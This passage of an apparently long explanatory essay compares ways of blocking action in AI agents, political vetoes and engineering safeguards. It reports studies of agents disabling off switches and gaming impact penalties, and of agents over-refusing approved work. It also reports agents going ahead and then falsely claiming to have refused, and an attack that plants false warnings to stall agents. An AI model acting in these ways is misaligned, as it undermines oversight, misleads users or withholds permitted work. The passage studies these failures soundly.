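A wait of two or three days is about right here, and the exact choice hardly matters. This assumes that the program works properly during the wait. If a live fault is draining $10 million a day, which is less than Compound's users were taking in the first few days, a two-day wait costs $20 million and prevents an expected loss of only $0.8 million. The proposal under review is then the repair, and a hurried repair may well be riskier than a routine update. But with the other figures unchanged, the repair would need a 25% chance of causing the $100 million loss before a two-day wait was worth its cost.

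## Software agents designed to prefer inaction

Approval gates, shields and time locks are outside the program that chooses an action. A designer can also build a preference for inaction into the program's own decision rule. This matters most for agents, which are programs that choose the action with the highest expected score on a numerical goal, because a block can keep an agent from reaching its goal. A robot that scores points for fetching coffee earns none if someone switches it off, so disabling its off switch raises its expected score, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself.

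### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this problem as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action and has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the person.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

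The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what the action is worth to her. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 8, or −2. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. If she is wrong 20% of the time, deferring is worth 4.8 − 1.6, or 3.2. If the delay lowers this value by 1, deferring is worth 2.2. If it lowers the value by more than 3.2, the robot should switch itself off instead.

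Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person than by choosing another option. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad, because the person's decision gives it useful information. They assume that waiting does no harm.

With a fallible judge, the best option depends on how confident the robot is:

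| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −11 | 0 | 3 | −0.4 |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

With these payoffs and the fallible judge, the robot should defer only if the chance is between about 33% and 89%. Pauker and Kassirer's rule for medical tests similarly recommends testing only when the probability of disease is between two thresholds. Sometimes a robot should not defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

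The upper threshold is also the design's main weakness. If the robot computes 95% when the true figure is 60%, it bypasses the person and gets −2 on average instead of 3.2. The robot also has less incentive to defer as it becomes more certain about what people want, even if it is wrong.

Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more readily but propose worse actions, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions available.

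The theory also depends on how people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors, so people err less when more is at stake. With β at 10, the person would wrongly stop the good action 27% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 12% of the time, and deferring would be worth 3.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this assumption typically unrealistic, as well as the assumption that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. It extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

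Two other assumptions are harder to relax. The first is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about her wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The second is that the robot's model of human preferences includes the true ones. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that the incentive to accept correction can fail when the model is wrong.

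### Penalties for side effects

An impact penalty avoids the need to model human preferences. It lowers an agent's score for actions that change the world a lot, whether or not anyone has listed those changes as harmful. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by its effect on what the agent could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some extra goals, which it doesn't pursue but uses as measuring instruments. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

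penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ is the total future reward the agent could earn on extra goal i after that choice. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a)/scale(s),

where R is the reward for its real task, the scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets how cautious it is.

Suppose there are three extra goals and doing nothing leaves each worth 10. A shortcut that breaks a vase changes these values to 10, 4 and 13, so the penalty is 0 + 6 + 3, or 9, and the scale is 30. With λ at 0.67, the shortcut loses 0.2 points. A detour that leaves the values at 10, 9 and 10 loses about 0.02, so the agent should take the detour unless the extra time would lose it more than 0.18 points.

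The formula penalises gains as well as losses because a robot that nobody can switch off can achieve more of almost any goal, so avoiding shutdown counts as a gain. When Turner and colleagues penalised only losses, the agent disabled its off switch.

Choosing the baseline for comparison is difficult. Turner and colleagues tried three in small grid worlds, and each could create a bad incentive:

| Baseline | What the agent compares its action with | What went wrong |
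|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the beginning | The agent blocked a moving pallet, because it treated ordinary change as damage |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saved a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent does nothing now | The agent disabled its off switch when it compared only the immediate effects |

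In the last case, shutdown was still two steps away, so an agent that did nothing now could disable the switch at the next step. Disabling it early therefore seemed to change little. The problem disappeared when the agent used a model to compare the consequences nine steps ahead, and this version passed all five of the researchers' tests. Its extra goals were randomly generated, which suggests that the designer doesn't have to guess the right ones, at least in a world with a few dozen squares and five possible moves.

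The penalty can also stop the agent from doing its job. In these tests, reaching the goal earned the agent 1 point and ended the episode, which reduced the value of every extra goal to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, so the net reward was 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished. Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the penalty to language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They note that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ, and they adjust it automatically as harmful outcomes occur.

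Doing nothing also carries no penalty under the stepwise baseline, which is reasonable for a factory robot but not for a car at 70 mph. A designer would have to replace "nothing" with a safe action such as staying in lane, and would therefore have to choose a safe state first.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer stays close to what people ordinarily do, instead of to doing nothing. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2016, and it works like this:

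1. The designer chooses a base policy that is reasonably safe, such as a model of how careful employees do the job.
2. The agent ranks the actions that the base policy might take by their expected score.
3. It keeps the best ones, up to a fraction q of the base policy's choices.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the base policy would choose it.

In the closed-form definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), an action with probability P under the base policy has a probability of at most P/q under the quantilizer. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up gives

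expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base policy.

This holds for any cost that is never negative, including harms the designer never thought of. The table shows the trade-off if the base policy causes a disaster once in 100,000 decisions and its scores follow a bell curve:

| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the base policy | Highest possible disaster rate |
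|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 100 |

Each tenfold cut in q raises the score by less than the one before but multiplies the possible risk by ten. The agent also cannot choose an excellent action that the base policy would never take. The bound applies to a single choice and weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes repeatedly. With q at 10%, a harmful sequence of three actions could become up to 1,000 times as likely as under the base policy.

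*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted base policy would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected cost. It cautions that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build the same restraint into any agents it creates. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how an agent could set its own threshold as it learns.

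### Asking a mentor

In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent that asks for help when it cannot rule out a bad outcome. It keeps a set of models of the world that fit its experience, and judges each plan by the model in which that plan does worst. Suppose a new method scores 10, 9 and −4 under three models, and a familiar one scores 4, 4 and 3. The new method has the higher average, 5 against 3.7, but the pessimistic agent compares −4 with 3 and chooses the familiar one.

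Such an agent would never try the new method, so it would never learn whether the method is safe. Cohen and Hutter therefore let the agent hand control to a mentor, usually a person, when the mentor seems likely to do better than the agent's own cautious plan. If the mentor uses the new method successfully, the agent can discard the model that predicted disaster. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes a kind of event that has not happened before. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and it asks for help less often over time.

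The proof requires the agent's set of models to include an accurate one, and the idealised agent would need far more computation than any real machine could supply. Much of the agent's usefulness also depends on its mentor. If the mentor never tries a better method, the agent may never learn that the method is safe. The agent needs help most often early on, when it knows least, and a busy mentor may develop the approval fatigue seen among Claude Code's users.

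### Tests of language-model agents

Today's language-model agents generally don't follow any of these decision rules. Their restraint comes from training and written instructions, so researchers have to measure it by experiment.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of office, finance, travel and other tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs only by a single change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting evidence. In one example, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a document, but the official registry lists the approved version as 2025.

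An agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25%. For tasks that change something, software checks whether the agent took the critical action. A language model judges the agent's final message.

Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling 59.5% of pairs correctly, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but stopped correctly on only 59.1% of those they shouldn't. If these two abilities were unrelated, the average model would get about 48% of pairs right, close to the actual 45.7%. An agent's success at a task is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it will notice when the same task has gone wrong.

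Models with similar overall scores can behave very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.5% of the sound tasks and stopped on 65.4% of the flawed ones, while Opus 4.7 completed 76.5% and stopped on 79.0%. An operator who fears needless action more than missed action would probably prefer Opus. The benchmark counts both errors equally, although sending money to the wrong person is usually much worse than asking an unnecessary question.

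The agents were no more likely to stop when the task would change data than when it only called for a report. They also often noticed the problem and continued anyway. Among failures where the problem emerged during the work, the agent had already received the warning sign from a tool in 74% of cases. Across all the flawed tasks, the outcomes were:

| What the agent did | Share of flawed tasks |
|---|---|
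| Stopped and said so | 59.9% |
| Stopped without a clear refusal or question | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

False claims of refusal are rare but especially dangerous, because the user has no reason to look for damage. Several agents also acted before checking whether they should. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions were contradictory. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account had too little money.

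Liu and colleagues ran each model only once on each task. They tested models available by May 2026, so later ones may do better. Three human reviewers judged 94% to 98% of a sample of the tasks to be well designed, so a few of the apparent failures may be due to faulty tasks.

### Stopping for false warnings

An obvious remedy is to tell agents to be more careful. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested this on 51 of the AgentAbstain pairs by adding a false warning to material that the agent would read while doing a legitimate task. The warning came from an untrustworthy source, and official records showed no problem. Xiao then counted how often an agent that completed the normal task failed the one with the false warning:

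| Model | Ordinary prompt | Caution-first prompt | Normal tasks completed (ordinary, caution-first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96%, 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98%, 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88%, 71% |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the number rose from 5 pairs to 44. The caution-first prompt did not change its overall success rate on normal tasks, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. Anyone who could add text to what the agent read could have stopped most of its work. For GPT-5.4, some of the increase may reflect a general loss of ability, since it also completed fewer normal tasks.

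Xiao then replaced the caution-first prompt with instructions to check a warning against official records or the document itself before stopping, and labelled each source's trustworthiness. On 15 document-analysis pairs, completion of the tasks with false warnings rose from 13% to 100% for Gemini, 27% to 100% for DeepSeek and 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. On 16 publishing tasks, completion rose from 38% to 75% for Gemini, 19% to 75% for DeepSeek and 31% to 38% for GPT-5.4. The models had completed 81%, 69% and 50% of the publishing tasks, respectively, with the ordinary prompt, so on these tasks checking sources mostly reversed losses caused by the caution-first prompt.

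Unlike a general instruction to be cautious, source checking gives the agent more information, but it works only if the agent can reach records that an attacker cannot change. In these tests, the experimenter supplied accurate trust labels, while a real system would need a way to establish them. Source checking improved task completion but did not reliably protect secrets. In 21 trials with genuinely confidential material in the publishing environment, the three models leaked it nine times with the ordinary prompt and six times with source checking. Most conditions had only one run per task, and GPT-5.4 was both a test subject and the judge of the answers.

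### Informed abstention

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that agents proceed too readily because developers train and test them mainly on completing tasks. They cite evidence that some graders give the same score of zero to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. They want developers to treat a justified pause as a success, provided that the agent identifies what is missing and says how to continue:

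- If a required detail is missing, such as which Sarah should receive a bonus, the agent should ask for it.
- If the agent cannot confirm that an earlier step worked, it should make one limited check, then hand over to a person if the doubt remains.
- If the user has not authorised a serious step, the agent should describe exactly what it is about to do and ask for approval.

They tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones, in personnel management and computer operations. Each model ran with no special policy, with a cautious prompt, and with external checks before every use of a tool, much like a shield. The table gives the share of hazardous scenarios blocked, followed by the share of safe tasks completed, for four of the models:

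| Model | No policy | Cautious prompt | External checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 79% | 83%, 4% | 90%, 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 29% | 76%, 8% | 90%, 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 46% | 82%, 63% | 91%, 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 92% | 63%, 83% | 88%, 75% |

With the cautious prompt, GPT-4o was almost useless because it kept refusing even after the user had explicitly approved the action. If 1% of real requests were hazardous, a needless action would have to be about 250 times as harmful as a missed one for these figures to justify the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on both measures with the same prompt, so a developer cannot predict the prompt's effect on a model without testing it.

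External checks blocked the most hazards for every model and usually restored usefulness, though Llama completed fewer safe tasks with them than without. These results probably overstate how well the checks work, because the researchers built the hazards around the same three kinds of gap that the checks look for. With only 24 safe scenarios, each one changes the completion rate by about four percentage points.

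The checks also require someone to specify which details each tool needs and which actions require approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think a small team could do this for a payroll agent, but that deciding on the rules for hundreds of different tools would become a governance problem that engineers could not solve alone.

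## Vetoes and separated powers in political institutions

Constitution writers had to decide who could block whom long before anyone built an automatic controller. In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton and James Madison defended the draft US constitution in newspaper essays now known as *The Federalist*. The draft let several bodies block one another, and both men argued that this was worth the delay.

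### Slow laws and quick execution

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison mainly wanted to keep any one branch of government from taking over the others. He argued that written limits would not be enough, so each branch needed the means and the motive to resist: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Slowness is a by-product of this design.

*The Federalist 62* (1788), which historians generally attribute to Madison, defends the difficulty of passing laws as a merit of the Senate, a second chamber whose agreement every law would need. Madison wrote that a single large assembly can give way to sudden passions, and that the states changed their laws so often that no prudent merchant would risk money on a new trade. He conceded that the extra check might sometimes do harm, but thought the American governments suffered from too much law-making. In terms of the decision threshold, he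 judged needless action to be a greater danger than failure to act. He also wanted the two chambers to differ as much as possible, because dissimilar bodies are less likely to join in a bad scheme. Engineers combine different kinds of sensors for much the same reason.

Hamilton, in *The Federalist 73* (1788), extended the argument to the president's veto. Critics objected that the legislature was probably wiser than any one man, and Hamilton replied that the president did not have to be wiser to be a useful check. Legislatures sometimes err through haste or faction, and every part of the government is unlikely to make the same mistake at once. The argument for redundant channels is the same, and it also assumes that the channels err independently. A veto would stop some good laws too, but Hamilton expected the benefit of stopping bad ones to amply outweigh that loss. Delay also has option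 value here, since a legislature can pass a blocked bill the following year.

Congress can override a presidential veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Hamilton thought this would make the veto more useful, because a president who was afraid to kill a law outright might still send it back for reconsideration. British kings, whose veto was absolute, had long since stopped using it. American presidents have since vetoed more than 2,500 bills, and Congress has overridden just over 110 of those vetoes.

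Hamilton wanted the executive to act faster than the legislature. *The Federalist 70* (1788) argues for a single president who would not need a council's consent, because one person can decide quickly and keep a secret. Hamilton wrote that speed in a legislature is more often an evil than a benefit, but that disagreement among those who carry out a law only weakens it and could be disastrous in a war. A chemical plant can similarly require several approvals to change the shutdown settings and none to shut down.

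Hamilton was much harsher about vetoes in *The Federalist 22* (1787), which attacked the existing confederation. Its most important decisions needed nine of the 13 states, so when some delegations stayed away, a state with about a sixtieth of the Union could stop everything. He wrote that people feel safe under such a rule because nothing improper is likely to happen, and forget the harm of leaving a bad situation as it is. This seems to conflict with his later praise for keeping things as they are, but the two essays are easier to reconcile given what each veto could block. The confederation had to raise troops and make peace, so a missed decision could be ruinous. The president's veto applied mostly to ordinary laws, and Congress could override it.

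### Two reviewers, or either of two

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz quantified this trade-off in the 1980s. They compared hierarchies, in which a project needs every reviewer's approval, with polyarchies, in which any one reviewer can approve it.

Suppose each reviewer accepts 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, independently of the other. If both must accept, 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of good projects pass, along with 4% of bad ones. This is 2-out-of-2 voting. If either can accept, a project fails only when both reject it, so 96% of good projects and 36% of bad ones pass. The last two columns of the table give the net result for 100 projects, counting +1 for each good project accepted and −1 for each bad one:

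| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Net result if 20 are good | Net result if 80 are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 20% | 0 | 60 |
| Both must accept | 64% | 4% | 9.6 | 50.4 |
| Either can accept | 96% | 36% | −9.6 | 69.6 |

Two reviewers should each have a veto when most proposals are bad, but either should be able to approve a proposal alone when most are good. Madison's complaint about excessive law-making was in effect a claim about the quality of the proposed laws.

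An American bill needs approval from the House, the Senate and usually the president. If each independently approved 80% of good bills and 20% of bad ones, 51% of good bills and 0.8% of bad ones would pass all three. But if two reviewers shared half of their mistakes about bad bills, about 11% of bad bills would get past both, compared with 4% if their mistakes were independent.

Letting any one member approve an action alone becomes more dangerous as the group grows. In 2016, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five laboratories have all made a discovery that would do more harm than good if published, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, even though all five mean well, because the most optimistic laboratory decides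 for everyone. Bostrom and his colleagues argue that people in this position should take into account that others could have acted and did not, and should lean towards what the group as a whole would choose.

Letting any one party block a project creates the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic party then decides. If a beneficial project needs the consent of all five laboratories, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing, the project has a 67% chance of being blocked. In a chamber of 200 members who each had a veto, a good law would pass only 13% of the time if each member had a 1% chance of wrongly opposing it.

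### How large a majority?

Most political bodies choose a rule somewhere between these extremes. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), sets out how a self-interested person would choose one before knowing which side of later votes he will be on. He would weigh two costs:

- External costs are the harm he expects from decisions that go against him. They are highest if any one member can act for the whole group. Under unanimity they are zero, because he can block whatever would hurt him.
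- Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, together with the value of worthwhile agreements that never come about.

External costs are very high when any one person can make decisions for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock illustrate this with a town where any resident can order repairs to his own street and everyone shares the bill. The town would spend far too much on streets.

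The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise slowly at first as the required majority grows, then very steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs 60 votes out of 100 and one member asks too much for their vote, its supporters can turn to someone else. If it needs all 100, they can't replace anyone, so each member can hold out for most of the benefit.

Buchanan and Tullock drew these curves without figures. For an invented example, let k be the number of people out of 100 who must agree, the external cost 100 − k, and the decision-making cost 10k/(100 − k):

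| People who must agree | External cost | Decision-making cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 3 | 78 |
| 51 | 49 | 10 | 59 |
| 68 | 32 | 21 | 53 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 99 | 1 | 990 | 991 |

The total is lowest at about 68, close to a two-thirds majority. If adverse decisions did three times as much harm, the best number would be about 82, and if they did a quarter as much, it would be about 37. Buchanan and Tullock therefore found nothing special about a simple majority. They expected people to want stricter rules for decisions that can take away their property or rights, and looser ones for routine business. The US Supreme Court agrees to hear a case if four of its nine judges, fewer than half, want to.

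The total must also be lower than the cost of leaving the matter to private arrangements. If that cost is 60 in the example, collective decisions are an improvement only when the rule requires more than 50 but fewer than 80 people to agree. Under a looser rule, people suffer too many decisions they dislike, and under a stricter one they put too much time and effort into reaching agreement. The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, points out that if agreement cost nothing to reach, a rational person would always want unanimity.

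### Veto players

Many laws have to pass several bodies with different rules, so a single percentage cannot describe how hard they are to change. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, compares countries by their veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement a change requires. He uses the term "winset of the status quo" for the set of changes that every veto player prefers to the present situation, which are the only ones that could pass. Adding a veto player adds a condition, so it can remove changes from this set but never add any. Interlock conditions combine in the same way, because an action is allowed only if all of them are met.

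Suppose a tax stands at 20%, and each player prefers whichever rate is closer to his ideal. A player whose ideal is 30% would accept anything between 20% and 40%. With more players, the possibilities are:

| Ideal rates of the veto players | New rates that could pass |
|---|---|
| 30% | Between 20% and 40% |
| 30% and 26% | Between 20% and 32% |
| 30%, 26% and 28% | Between 20% and 32% |
| 30%, 26% and 22% | Between 20% and 24% |
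| 30%, 26% and 15% | None |

The player at 28% makes no difference, because he accepts any change that the players on either side of him both accept. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) calls such a player "absorbed". Counting the vetoes in a constitution can therefore mislead. A French president's power to refuse government decrees hardly matters when he belongs to the parliamentary majority. When the right held parliament under François Mitterrand, a socialist, he refused to sign the government's decrees, and it had to pass the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

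The result describes how much can change. Tsebelis takes no side on whether change is desirable, since people who like the status quo will like whatever protects it. But he adds that a system needs to be decisive when failing to agree leads to something worse than the status quo. For instance, parts of the US government shut down if Congress and the president cannot agree on funding, so blocking a budget, like cutting an aircraft's engines in flight, does not lead to a safe state.

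### The liberum veto

The best-known legislature in which every member could veto is the Sejm, the parliament of Poland and Lithuania. Under the liberum veto, a single deputy could stop a proposal and end the session. His objection also cancelled everything the session had already agreed, because the Sejm treated its laws as one package. In 1652, Władysław Siciński became the first deputy to break up a session alone, by refusing to extend it past its time limit.

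About a third of the roughly 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. The failures became more frequent over time. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only the Sejm of 1736 passed any laws.

Many of the vetoes were deliberate obstruction rather than honest mistakes. Neighbouring powers, above all Russia and Prussia, paid deputies to stop reforms that might have strengthened the country. Hamilton, who likened the American confederation to the "Polish Diet", explained that strict voting rules attract foreign bribes because a foreign power has to corrupt fewer people when fewer votes can block a measure. In a body of 13, blocking a measure takes seven members if a majority decides, five if a decision needs nine votes, and one if it needs all 13.

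Polish nobles defended the veto as a protection against royal tyranny, and their kings never became absolute rulers. Deputies could get around it by forming a confederation, a league whose Sejm decided by majority. The constitution of May 1791 abolished the veto, but Poland's neighbours had already taken part of its territory and by 1795 had taken the rest. The veto was not solely to blame, since Poland also had very powerful magnates and much stronger neighbours, but it gave both an easy way to block reform of the state.

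### Do more vetoes mean fewer laws?

Tsebelis tested his theory in 1999 on laws about working time and working conditions passed in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Coalition governments whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer significant laws, as the theory predicts. His later book, *Veto Players* (Princeton University Press), adds tests on other industrialised countries and on European Union legislation.

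Until 1987, the EU's member governments in practice decided by unanimity, so each was a veto player. The Single European Act then introduced qualified majority voting, and Tsebelis notes that hundreds of new laws completed the single market within five years. The timing fits the theory well, but the rule change was probably not the only cause. The governments already had a list of nearly 300 measures and a 1992 deadline before the new rule took effect, so they had largely agreed on what to do.

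These studies show that vetoes reduce legislation, which defenders of vetoes never denied. Hamilton would reply that gridlock also stops bad laws, and a count of laws doesn't show whether the blocked ones were good or bad. In the example with two reviewers, requiring both to accept cuts the number of projects that pass by 16 out of 100, whether 20 or 80 of them are good. This improves the outcome when 20 are good and worsens it when 80 are.

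Hamilton's reply also has a weakness. Repealing a bad law takes the same votes as passing a good one, so a veto protects bad laws already in force. This matters less if the existing laws are mostly sound and people have made plans that rely on them, as Madison's merchants did. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, describes the predominant view among political scientists that countries with more veto players can commit to a policy more easily but have more difficulty adapting it when circumstances change.

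### Where machines and governments differ

The arithmetic of errors applies to legislators as well as to sensors, provided that everyone could agree afterwards which decisions were mistakes. Whether the pressure in a vessel was dangerous has a factual answer, but whether it was a mistake to pass a tariff that helps farmers and hurts shopkeepers does not, so the probability of wrongly passing the tariff has no agreed value. Buchanan and Tullock avoid this difficulty by having people choose the decision rule before they know whether they will win or lose under it. They acknowledge that their analysis breaks down in a society with a permanent dominant group, whose members already know which side they will be on.

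Veto holders also differ from pressure sensors because they can bargain. They may block a law they think is good in order to get something else, such as a new bridge. Some of this bargaining is useful, because it can compensate people whom a law would harm. It also makes the number of vetoes a poor measure of their effect. Hamilton expected the threat of a veto to keep people from proposing bad measures at all. If he was right, a veto that works perfectly might never appear in the records. Software agents fall somewhere between physical control systems and political institutions, because an agent such as Claude Code may propose something else when it is blocked.

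Political parties complicate the argument from independence. The American constitution gives representatives, senators and presidents different terms of office and different electorates, but a single party can win all three. The three reviewers may then act as little more than one. According to Tsebelis, American parties are not disciplined enough for the three to merge completely, but the distance between their positions changes with elections. The equivalent in a plant would be 2-out-of-2 voting that became a single channel every few years with no change to the wiring. Nobody can measure the overlap as engineers do, because laws have no test cases with known answers.

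Hamilton objected to an executive council partly because it would hide who was to blame. A leader could claim that his council had overruled him, and voters could not check. He thought a small council was the worst arrangement, since its members could easily conspire and still blame one another. In a control system with three voting processors, logging the votes removes this doubt about which one was responsible.

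A veto lasts only if people accept it. One that protects a minority's rights may be worth having even if it blocks laws that would benefit most people, and a law that passes with broad consent may be easier to enforce. But a majority may remove a veto that frustrates it for long enough. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied upper houses and similar institutions in democracies, some of which, including Denmark, abolished theirs. They found that highly restrictive vetoes were more likely to be weakened or abolished, unless the parties that controlled the government consistently had similar strength in the second body. Tsebelis expects that where a political system cannot change its policies, judges and officials may start making the decisions instead, or the government may fall.

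### Making it easier to block than to act

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a very powerful AI that would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and would act where those wishes agreed. Its predictions might be wrong, so, as with a political veto, stopping an action would take less agreement than starting one. Actions that left fewer possible futures open would need more agreement. Strong objections from a minority could therefore defeat a plan that most people mildly favoured.

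This resembles a supermajority rule, except that the voters are the AI's predictions of people. Nobody could bribe these voters, and they could not hold out for a better offer. But one program would produce all the predictions, so a flaw in its method would be a common-cause failure across billions of votes. Yudkowsky offered an outline, and nobody knows how to compute what it calls for.

The asymmetry also assumes that the world is tolerably safe while the AI does nothing. If the predicted wishes conflicted over how to respond to a pandemic, the rule would favour waiting while the disease spread.

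## Blocks that do not release

Every block needs a release, and the release can fail even if the block works. The condition for release may be impossible to meet, for example because the sensor that should report "door closed" has broken. The release may need electricity or a person that isn't available, as when Waymo's cars waited for remote staff who had a backlog of requests. Or nobody may have the authority to lift a block, even when almost everyone wants it lifted. Compound's developers had to wait days to install a fix that no voter opposed, and under the liberum veto a parliament could not overrule a single deputy.

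Designers can predict many of these failures by listing everything a release depends on, then checking whether the emergency that triggers the block would also disable any of it. For example, if a switch room has an electric lock that stays shut without power, a power cut locks out the person who could restore the supply.

### The isolation condensers at Fukushima

Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had two isolation condensers, which could cool the reactor without pumps. Steam rose from the reactor into tubes inside a tank of water, condensed there and ran back down under gravity. Each condenser's pipework had four motorised valves, two inside the reactor's containment vessel and two outside. Three normally stayed open, and operators used the fourth to start and stop the cooling.

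Because these pipes left the containment vessel, a break could release radioactive steam. A detection circuit therefore closed all four valves if it sensed a break. Its designers made it fail-safe, like a railway's track relay, so losing battery power had the same effect as detecting a break.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake shut the reactor down, and a tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment less than an hour later. A committee appointed by the Japanese government investigated, and published an interim report that December. The main events were:

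| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:46 pm | Earthquake; reactor shuts down |
| 2:52 pm | Both condensers start automatically |
| About 3:03 pm | Operators stop them because the reactor is cooling too fast |
| 3:17 to 3:34 pm | Operators run one condenser on and off |
| About 3:37 pm | Flooding cuts off the power |
| 6:18 pm | Some battery power returns; operators open the two outer valves |
| 6:25 pm | Operators close one of them again |
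| 9:30 pm | Operators reopen it |

The committee concluded that the detection circuit probably lost power while the valve motors still had it, so the valves received a command to close while they could still move. The inner valves ran on a separate supply that was also failing, and nobody could establish how far they had closed.

The condenser happened to be off at that moment because the operators had just closed the fourth valve during normal temperature control. The isolation command left them with up to four valves to reopen instead of one. Nobody could reach the two inside the containment vessel, and reopening them required electricity, the loss of which had triggered the block.

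The indicator lights had also gone out, so the operators could not see which valves were open. Managers in the plant's emergency centre believed for hours that the condenser was working. When the operators opened the outer valves at 6:18 pm, they saw steam, but it soon stopped. They feared the tank was empty and shut the condenser down again. Months later, the tank was still about two-thirds full. None of the operators on duty had ever used the condensers in a real emergency.

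The fail-safe design made sense for a smaller fault. If a single fuse blows in a plant that otherwise has power, other systems can cool the reactor, so closing the condenser does little harm and protects against an undetected leak. But the circuit could not distinguish a blown fuse from a flood that cut power to the whole site. When the whole site loses power, a pipe break may still be very unlikely, but the condenser is one of the few means of cooling left. In terms of the decision threshold, F had become enormous while p had hardly changed.

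Leaving the valves where they were would have been better that day, though it might not have saved the reactor. Later calculations suggest that the water had fallen to the top of the fuel by about 6 pm. A condenser that ran all afternoon would probably have given the operators several more hours, after which they would have needed to refill its tank.

### Three disturbances and out

At Fukushima, people tried to release the block and couldn't. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) describes how data centres in Virginia suddenly stopped drawing about 1,500 megawatts from the grid. Their block worked as intended but stayed in place until somebody released it by hand.

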